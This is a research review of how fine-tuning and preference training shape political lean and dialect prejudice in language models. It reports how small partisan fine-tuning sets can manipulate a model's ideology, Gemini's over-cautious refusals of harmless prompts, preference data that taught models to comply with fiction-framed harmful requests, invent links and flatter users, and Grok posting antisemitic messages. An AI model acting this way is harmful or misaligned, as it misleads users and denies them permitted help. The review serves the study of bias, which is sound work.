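The most striking results on political lean come from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of under 100 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic. GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers, which gave a score for each topic:

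lean = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

The score runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2. Both models initially leaned left on most topics. After GPT-3.5 was trained on right-leaning answers, some of its scores on economic questions moved by nearly 2, as its answers went from almost entirely left-leaning to almost entirely right-leaning.

Much smaller sets also worked. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning examples about gender and sexuality lowered its score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning examples hardly moved the score, though larger sets did. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan examples into 52,000 ordinary ones, and the model's lean still shifted substantially, even though only 2 percent of the examples were partisan. A carelessly prepared batch of answers in a large fine-tuning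 set could have the same effect.

These figures probably overstate the effect on everyday answers. Chen and colleagues' template for generating responses calls for one that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so the test mostly measures which side a model picks when told to pick one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrases. To check this, the researchers gave the models the Political Compass Test and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. The models' political lean still moved in the expected directions.

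*PoliTune*, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, took 9,000 examples from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and 11,000 from Democratic subreddits. Llama 3 70B selected the posts and wrote an instruction that each post could answer. Training on the posts alone was an inefficient way to move a model's position on the Political Compass. Training on the posts with the instructions moved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a Mistral model of similar size toward the intended side. Raw text did shift Llama 2 in Waight and colleagues' experiment, but that text came from state-scripted documents, which were probably more uniform than forum posts.

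Training on the posts also made the answers worse. One model strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but the reason it gave, that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, supports the opposite view. A Mistral model trained on the left-leaning posts called itself a libertarian. Agiza and colleagues got longer and more coherent answers by using DPO to train on pairs of opposing answers written by Llama 3 70B, 2,800 for the right and 2,300 for the left. Their evidence is thin. It consists of the Political Compass, selected samples, and GPT-4's scores for answers to five prompts, two of which are identical in the paper, and it shows the direction of the shift better than its size.

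### Speaking for a party on request

A developer may want a model that can represent every side accurately instead of one that moves toward a single side. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for a voting advice website. Each prompt named a party, a language and a political question. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a method called ORPO, which adds a penalty:

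loss = supervised loss − λ × log(r ÷ (1 + r))

Here r is the odds the model gives a comment by someone from the named party, divided by the odds it gives a comment on the same question by someone from another party. λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model finds the two comments equally likely, r is 1 and the logarithm adds 0.69 (before multiplying by λ). If it gives the named party's comment nine times the odds of the other, the logarithm adds only 0.11. The model therefore has to learn how the parties differ, as well as how Swiss politicians write.

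The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the generated comments resembled real ones.

| Model | Resemblance to real comments |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no extra training | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no examples | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, a few examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

Without examples, ChatGPT gave nearly the same progressive answer for every party when asked about equal opportunities in education. The ORPO model's answers for different parties shared only about half as many words as ChatGPT's did. Human judges preferred the ORPO model's comments about 60 percent of the time, mostly because they were more accurate. When judges chose based on nuance, they preferred its comments in only 44 percent of comparisons, though with 27 cases that could be chance. Stammbach and colleagues suggest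 asking the model for each party's view and having GPT-4o combine them into a balanced overview. This does not require a model that is neutral by default, but the model that writes the overview could add its own bias.

The comments came with the candidates' ages, and Stammbach and colleagues suggest training on age in the same way. However, people who run for parliament at 70 are not typical of their age group.

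### Why lean seems easy or hard to move

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found that fine-tuning had a strong effect, but with limits. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and presented each with the two possible answers in both orders, making 20,000 examples. They then used DPO to train the left-leaning version of a model to prefer agreeing with the left-wing statements and disagreeing with the right-wing ones, and the right-leaning version to prefer the reverse.

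They then asked a 3-billion-parameter Phi model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether they agreed with statements from European voting advice websites. The answers shifted by about the same amount in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, although all the training was in English. The right-leaning training had a much stronger effect than the left-leaning training, because both models already leaned left and had less room to move further that way. But when the models wrote short opinionated summaries instead, nearly all of them still leaned left, and those trained to lean right did so only somewhat less.

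The table compares the studies.

| Study | Examples | What they trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 | Short arguments for one side | Large shifts, including on other topics |
| Agiza and colleagues | 2,300 to 11,000 | Posts, or arguments by a model | Shift toward the intended side |
| Stammbach and colleagues | About 100,000 comments | Candidates' own comments | Closer match to each party on request |
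| Weeber and colleagues | 20,000 per side | Agreeing or disagreeing | Large shift in short answers, small shift in summaries |

The kind of answer in the training set explains the differences better than the number of examples, since Chen and colleagues got large shifts with the smallest sets. Training a model to reply "I disagree" to left-wing statements gives it no new arguments for the other side, so when it writes a summary it probably falls back on arguments from its earlier training. Chen and colleagues' examples contained arguments, and their test required arguments too. This explanation remains a guess, because no study has varied the kind of answer while keeping everything else the same.

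Researchers also describe similar results in different ways. A model whose lean goes from −0.8 to −0.3 has moved a long way to the right but still leans left. Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the shift, while the finding about summaries focuses on the final lean.

All four studies trained models to take a side or speak for a party, while a developer correcting a bias usually wants the model to end up near the middle, which may be harder. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) offers some encouragement because it describes three models fine-tuned to express a range of positions from progressive left to conservative right, not only the two extremes. Adding instructions to the prompt made little further difference. But a model that always recommends a compromise is not treating both sides equally, so examples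 meant to teach even-handed answers have to present each side's case well.

### Effects on topics left out of training

After fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. Chen and colleagues had removed training questions that touched on more than one topic, so overlap between topics is unlikely to explain why the lean spread. One plausible reason is that political opinions tend to appear together in the text a model was originally trained on. People who write against gun control often also write against immigration, so the model may learn to sound like that kind of writer rather than learn a single opinion.

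This makes it risky to cancel a left lean with right-leaning examples. For example, a model might score −0.8 on gender, −0.4 on the economy and 0 on immigration. If the new examples raise every score by 0.4, the results are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The average is now neutral, but the model still leans left on gender and now leans right on immigration. A shift on science could also make the model less accurate about topics such as climate change, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

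Good behaviour learned through fine-tuning doesn't always carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude on ethical dilemmas resembling a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it on a much smaller set of conversations in which it gave users reasoned advice improved both. This suggests that a fine-tuning set meant to reduce bias should contain varied examples that explain why an answer is fair, rather than hundreds of near-copies of the test questions.

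### Accuracy and refusals

The limited evidence mostly suggests that fine-tuning does little harm to a model's general ability. Solaiman and Dennison compared their largest fine-tuned model with the original on 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language. The two models' scores were within 1 percentage point of each other on 12 tests and less than 3 points apart on the rest. The fine-tuned model did worse on 12 tests and better on 6. If fine-tuning had no effect and the tests were independent, the fine-tuned model would still do worse on at least 12 about one time in eight, so this is not clear evidence of harm.

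Weeber and colleagues found that their training hardly changed the share of valid answers, so the models had not become noticeably less willing to respond. They did not test other abilities. A larger or more restrictive set of examples could still harm a model. For instance, if many of the examples show refusals to give an opinion, the model may start refusing requests for facts too.

### Over-correction in Google's image generator

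In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" because the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

According to Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the company tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want every player to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a particular kind of person, like a white vet with a dog, or for a historical setting. The model also became much more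 cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan doesn't explain how Google did the tuning, so the case doesn't prove that fine-tuning on examples causes over-correction. But examples that show only when to apply a rule, and never when not to, could easily cause the same fault. A model trained to describe old people as active and good with computers might play down the fact that hearing loss becomes more common with age. The question about vaccines guards against this, and the test set should include such questions too.

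### Checks for a superficial fix

A developer can detect most of these faults by running the same tests before and after fine-tuning. The results below are invented for a hypothetical model whose developer wanted to remove a left lean on gender and the economy.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lean on the trained topics | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| The same topics in German | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Speeches and summaries on the trained topics | −0.45 | −0.40 |
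| Lean on policing, left out of training | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Lean on immigration, left out of training | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 78% | 74% |
| Harmless questions refused | 1% | 6% |

The third row shows that the model has learned to give different short answers but still writes much the same speeches, so the first row alone would make the fine-tuning look more successful than it was. The lean on policing has barely changed, and a new lean has appeared on immigration.

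The developer should hold out whole subjects rather than individual questions, because one question about the minimum wage will resemble another, and should do so before anyone drafts an answer. The held-out set should include topics on which the model was already neutral, since an average over left-leaning topics would hide the new lean on immigration.

Weeber and colleagues found that shifts carry over between major Western languages, so the good result in German is expected and does not show that the change is deep. They did not test languages such as Arabic or Chinese, so developers whose users speak those languages should have native speakers write new questions about local politics.

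Indirect tasks should not ask for the model's opinion. For political lean, they can include the speeches and paired requests used to test ordinary answers. For ageism, the developer can ask the model to score résumés that differ only in the applicant's age, or to plan one computer course for a 30-year-old and another for a 70-year-old. A model that has only learned to say that age doesn't matter may still give the older applicant a lower score.

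Detecting a loss of general ability after fine-tuning requires a large enough test. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 76 percent is about 3.7 points, so the fall from 78 to 74 only just exceeds it. A real fall is easier to detect if developers give both versions of the model the same questions and count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

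The developer should also fine-tune a second copy on the same number of equally well-written answers about subjects such as cooking and travel. If that copy's refusals also rise to 6 percent, the cause is the training procedure or the style of the answers. If they stay at 1 percent, the examples about bias are the cause, and the developer can check them for unnecessary refusals.

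## Training on human and AI judgments

Preference training, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers, can correct a bias that a model learned from web text. But it also lets the raters' opinions shape the model, much as Reddit users' votes shaped the corpus.

### From a rating to a changed answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should Congress raise the federal minimum wage?" and the model writes two answers:

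- Answer A explains how a rise would help low-paid workers and mentions possible job losses in one sentence.
- Answer B explains the possible job losses and mentions the benefit to low-paid workers in one sentence.

A rater picks A, and the developer stores the question with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. The reward model then gives each answer a score, r. A standard formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

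P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.5, it predicts only a 43 percent chance that a rater will prefer A. Since the rater picked A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. One rating changes the scores little, but if 65 percent of raters prefer answers like A across thousands of similar pairs, the gap between the scores settles near log(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or 0.62.

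The developer now trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β gives the reward more influence. DPO is meant to produce the same result by using the increase in an answer's probability since the start of training as the answer's reward.

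Suppose left-leaning raters prefer answer A 80 percent of the time, right-leaning raters prefer it 30 percent of the time, and the assistant was at first equally likely to write either answer.

| Raters | Prefer A | Assistant writes A, β = 1 | Assistant writes A, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% left, 30% right | 65% | 65% | 96% |
| Half and half | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| 30% left, 70% right | 45% | 45% | 27% |

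Every row uses the same corpus, but the choice of raters determines which answer most users see. These figures exaggerate the usual effect, because most rated pairs have nothing to do with politics and raters often choose an answer for its clarity or correctness.

### Who the raters are

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders know little about who rated the answers in most preference datasets. One exception is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, which reports a survey of 19 raters. About three quarters of them were under 35, none was 65 or over, and more came from the Philippines or Bangladesh than from the United States. The survey is old and too small to describe the industry. Still, older people, who are missing from Reddit, were also missing from this group of raters.

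Raters' beliefs affect their judgments even on tasks that seem to have little to do with politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans about their politics and attitudes, and had them rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American Language (AAL), and five contained swearing but no slurs.

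Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44). Racism ratings correlated more strongly (−0.57) with participants' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. Participants who scored high on that scale were also more likely to call the AAL posts offensive, and people with traditional values objected more to swearing. A filter or reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn different rules depending on who rated the posts.

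In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, which is closer to how developers collect ratings. People with more racist beliefs still tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings, but the association was weaker, and party politics was not a significant predictor. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives may therefore fail to balance the attitudes most closely related to the ratings. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used. On prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores agreed more with ratings from people who scored high on the racism scale than with ratings from people who scored low.

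### Political lean in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

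The researchers then tested whether a reward model trained only to prefer true statements would also be politically biased. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They removed the examples that touched on politics, which made up less than about 2 percent of any collection. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection favoured left-leaning statements, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

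Style was one possible cause, because a model could confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both used "not" more often. A simple model that counted only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections, so style explains little of it.

The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate change and labour unions, and the right on taxation. The published regression implies that the truth-trained models also favoured the right on the death penalty, while the ordinary reward models favoured the left. So training for truth cannot explain why the chatbots in IssueBench wrote mostly against the death penalty.

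The experiment can't establish that the facts favour the left, because the lean may already have been in Pythia before any training on truth. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it started from. They had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", than models built on Google's Gemma, which gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. They did not measure political lean. A useful control for Fulay and colleagues' experiment would be to train the same Pythia models on an unrelated preference, such as shorter answers, and see whether they still favoured the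 left.

GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for the side it agreed with. Fulay and colleagues checked the pairs carefully but acknowledge this risk.

In a later audit, *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to Pew questions. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, which is not the group one would expect if the models leaned left. Yet two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, appear to be among the three that Fulay and colleagues tested.

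Differences in method may explain the conflict. Fulay and colleagues looked at which of two statements scored higher. Elle converted the scores for all of a question's options into a distribution and compared it with the distribution of people's answers. Under Elle's method, a reward model that gives every option nearly the same score will resemble a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever their politics. Comparing two statements directly is more useful for predicting what an assistant will learn, because preference training depends on which answer scores higher.

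### Unintended lessons in preference data

Preference data can also teach behaviour that neither the raters nor the developer wanted. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes an audit of Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, passed the pairs through a model and used the concepts it computed for each one to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the model then learned.

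The audit unexpectedly found that in some pairs the chosen answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, while the rejected answer refused. Training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with such requests. It also taught them to offer web links, nearly all invented, on sensitive topics and to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Correcting the data restored the refusals and kept the general improvement from training, but only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery.

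In related work on OLMo 2, Goodfire removed the pairs of answers that a detector had linked to a harmful behaviour, and the behaviour fell by 63 percent after retraining. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78 percent, which suggests that many of the original labels were the wrong way round. The researchers could trace behaviour to single examples because the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes both answers in every pair (Ai2, 2026). Outsiders cannot trace behaviour this way in ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

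Goodfire's account doesn't cover political lean. A developer could use the same method to look for it, but reading only the political pairs may not be enough, because a model can pick up a judge's tastes from pairs on other subjects. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines which brands models recommend. A search of OLMo 3's preference data found almost no brand recommendations, yet preference training changed the models' choices. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 picked pesto 5 percent of the time as a base model, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after DPO.

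An AI model judged half of OLMo 3's pairs. GPT-4o was the only judge for another open dataset, Tulu 3, and training on those judgments moved the model's brand choices 8 percentage points toward GPT-4o's. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 14 points and the researchers had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data. Nobody has shown that political opinions spread in the same way. If they do, a model could pick up the judge's political lean even if the developer deleted every political pair.

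### Open and covert prejudice

Raters can penalise an openly racist answer, but they are less likely to notice when a model treats people differently because of their dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models for dialect prejudice.

They used 2,019 tweets in AAL, each paired with a version in mainstream American English that had the same meaning. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For each adjective x,

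association = average of log(P(x | AAL text) ÷ P(x | mainstream text))

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3 percent after an AAL tweet and 0.2 percent after its mainstream version, that pair contributes log 1.5, or 0.41. The prompts contain no mention of race. People who speak different dialects often write about different subjects, so the researchers also ran the test on unmatched tweets and got similar results.

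The adjectives the models associated most closely with AAL were more negative than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. When the prompt named African Americans, the models chose much more favourable adjectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives in that case and only negative ones in the dialect test.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, they convicted AAL speakers in 68.7 percent of cases and mainstream speakers in 62.1 percent. In cases where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for AAL speakers and 22.8 percent for mainstream speakers. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are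 evidence of prejudice in the models rather than estimates of harm in real trials. Tests with other dialects and with misspelled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained using human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

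| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| AAL text, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Open stereotypes improved greatly, which widened the gap between open and covert stereotypes from 1.37 to 2.08 points. The change in covert stereotypes was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who tested only for open stereotypes would think the problem had nearly gone. But this compares only two models, which differ in more than feedback training, so it can't show that feedback training caused the change.

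In a controlled experiment for *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B and one of them to a Mistral model, then repeated the dialect test. Covert associations barely changed with any method, while open ones changed more. Training for three times as long, using other preference datasets and translating the preference data into AAL did not meaningfully change the overall pattern.

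Their results differ from those of the *Nature* study in some ways. Llama 3 associated AAL with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and all the models were negative about African Americans when the prompt named them. Covert prejudice therefore takes different forms in different models, but their experiments support the finding that preference training leaves it largely unchanged, at least for small open models.

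### Dialect in newer models

Newer models still treat the dialects differently. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the AAL versions less favourably, especially for how articulate and sophisticated they were. The gap usually grew when a model rated both versions together, by about 52 percent on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get a more biased result than one who has it score each applicant separately.

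When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in, the bias often got worse. The *Nature* study named a racial group instead of a dialect, which could explain why its results seem to contradict this finding. Preference training could easily teach a model to speak well of Black people without teaching it to respect AAL.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on words relevant to housing, such as "shady" and "reliable". On average, negative words were about 17 percent more likely after a sentence in African American Language (AAL) than after its mainstream version. These effects are small, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details such as a person's favourite colour. Some opposites also both became more likely, such as "dirty" and "clean" for AAL speakers as roommates, so part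 of the effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than from a consistent stereotype.

Reward models are also less accurate on African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues used a set of rules to translate 1,843 test examples into AAL, then ran 17 reward models on them. The models' agreement with the correct preferences fell by an average of 4 percentage points. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the exchange was in mainstream English, but below it when the exchange was in AAL.

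All 17 models scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers translated into AAL. But only six preferred mainstream English on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, so awkward automatic translation probably explains part of the first result. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) likewise found that reward models' preference between the dialects changed with the task and the model. It also found that language models, including GPT-5.5, still solve reasoning problems less accurately when the question is in AAL. The evidence is therefore stronger for this drop in accuracy than for a general bias against AAL in reward models' scores.

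### A narrower range of opinion

Preference training can make a model's opinions less varied even if the raters represent the public perfectly. In the minimum wage example, a balanced panel preferred answer A 55 percent of the time, but with β = 5 the assistant wrote it 73 percent of the time. With β = 10, it would write it 88 percent of the time. The training rewards the more popular answer every time, so the assistant can end up giving nearly always an answer that only a slight majority of raters preferred.

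Tuned models give less varied answers than base models, as Occhipinti and colleagues found with ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Sorensen and colleagues reported that base models' answers to survey questions were distributed more like people's than aligned models' answers were. Both studies compare models before and after all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the narrowing comes from preference training rather than supervised fine-tuning.

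Sometimes training replaces one dominant answer with another. On a question about sauces, OLMo 3's base model chose ketchup 72 percent of the time. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the model chose pesto 67 percent of the time, so its top answer was no more dominant than before. Different companies' models could still become more alike in their opinions if their developers rely on the same AI judge.

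Less variety in an assistant's answers can be harmless. If it sets out the main positions on the minimum wage in every answer, its answers will resemble one another, but each user will see a wide range of views. Less variety does harm when the assistant argues for one side, or when researchers use it to simulate a survey.

### What four developers have disclosed

Anthropic has described its training in the most detail. In its November 2025 account of political bias, it said it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that readers could not tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Anthropic also asks for balance in Claude's system prompt. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues by default, and it has Claude use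 the document to rank possible answers for training. Anthropic has not published those rankings or a comparison of Claude with and without this training, so the training's effect is unknown. On the Washington Post's questions, Claude gave fewer one-sided answers than ChatGPT.

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions on a contested question and weight them according to the evidence. When OpenAI introduced the document in May 2024, it said it intended to use the rules to guide researchers and the people who rate answers. Outsiders can use the rules to judge whether an answer is what OpenAI wanted, but the ratings are private. They have found that ChatGPT often falls short of the rules, although the size of the political lean they measure depends heavily on the test.

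In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about half as often. Meta outlined the stages of post-training but did not say which one produced the change, and it did not publish the questions. In Anthropic's paired test, Llama 4 had the lowest score for even-handedness, partly because of polite evasions. Anthropic is a competitor, but its result suggests that counting refusals can miss unequal help. Meta's explanation for the left lean is also incomplete, since OLMo's fine-tuning data leaned further left than its web text.

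xAI has tried to move Grok through both instructions and training. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that internal documents told the workers who train Grok to watch for "woke ideology". In June, Elon Musk asked X users to supply politically incorrect but true statements for training. Neither report shows what xAI eventually used or what effect it had.

Changes to Grok's instructions are easier to track because xAI began publishing its system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On July 8, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and later apologised, blaming a code change that had been live for 16 hours and had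 restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of users' posts. xAI said the change was separate from the underlying model, which would make the episode evidence about instructions rather than training.

In September 2025, The New York Times compared Grok's answers under different versions of its instructions. It found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the newspaper's political questions to the right, while others, mostly on social issues, had moved left. A system prompt can therefore change the political slant of a chatbot's answers within hours, without any new ratings, and the change is just as easy to reverse. In the Post's test a year later, Grok still gave left-leaning answers more often than not, so any training meant to move it right had no lasting effect on that measure.

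### Choosing who judges

A developer can start by recruiting raters from several groups. In their second study, Sap and colleagues had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rate each post. The developer should keep every rating instead of only the majority vote, because taking the majority adds to the skew. In the first panel of the minimum wage example, 65 percent of raters prefer answer A, but a majority of three randomly chosen raters would prefer it 72 percent of the time. Balancing raters by party does not balance them by age, dialect or attitudes to race, so the developer needs to ask about those too.

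Averaging ratings can still reward an answer that one group strongly dislikes. To avoid this, the developer can train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and favour answers that no group scores badly. In this invented example, answer C gives both sides of the minimum wage debate equal space.

| Answer | Left-leaning raters' model | Right-leaning raters' model | Average | Lower of the two |
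|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranking by the average score favours A, while ranking by the lower score favours C. The method works only if the two reward models use comparable scales and each has enough ratings. The models may also share a bias from the language model they started from, as Christian and colleagues' results suggest, so the developer should check them against new human ratings. On questions of settled fact, the method would let a group that rejects the evidence block a correct answer, so those questions need a separate test of accuracy.

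Having an AI judge apply written principles costs less than paying human raters, and outsiders can read and criticise the principles. If the developer changes a rule, the judge can rate all the pairs of answers again. But the judge may interpret "balanced" according to its own bias, and the assistant may also pick up its other preferences. A developer can test for this by having judges from two companies rate the same pairs, training a small model on each set of ratings, and comparing the models' answers. If the models show different biases, the written principles have not removed the judge's influence.

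None of these methods has yet solved covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of AAL and mainstream English equally. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give the AAL and mainstream English versions of a tweet the same scores. The gap in scores shrank for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but grew for eight of the 12 when it compared them side by side. Because an improvement in separate ratings may not carry over to other tasks, developers should test the model on the task it will perform, such as ranking applicants.
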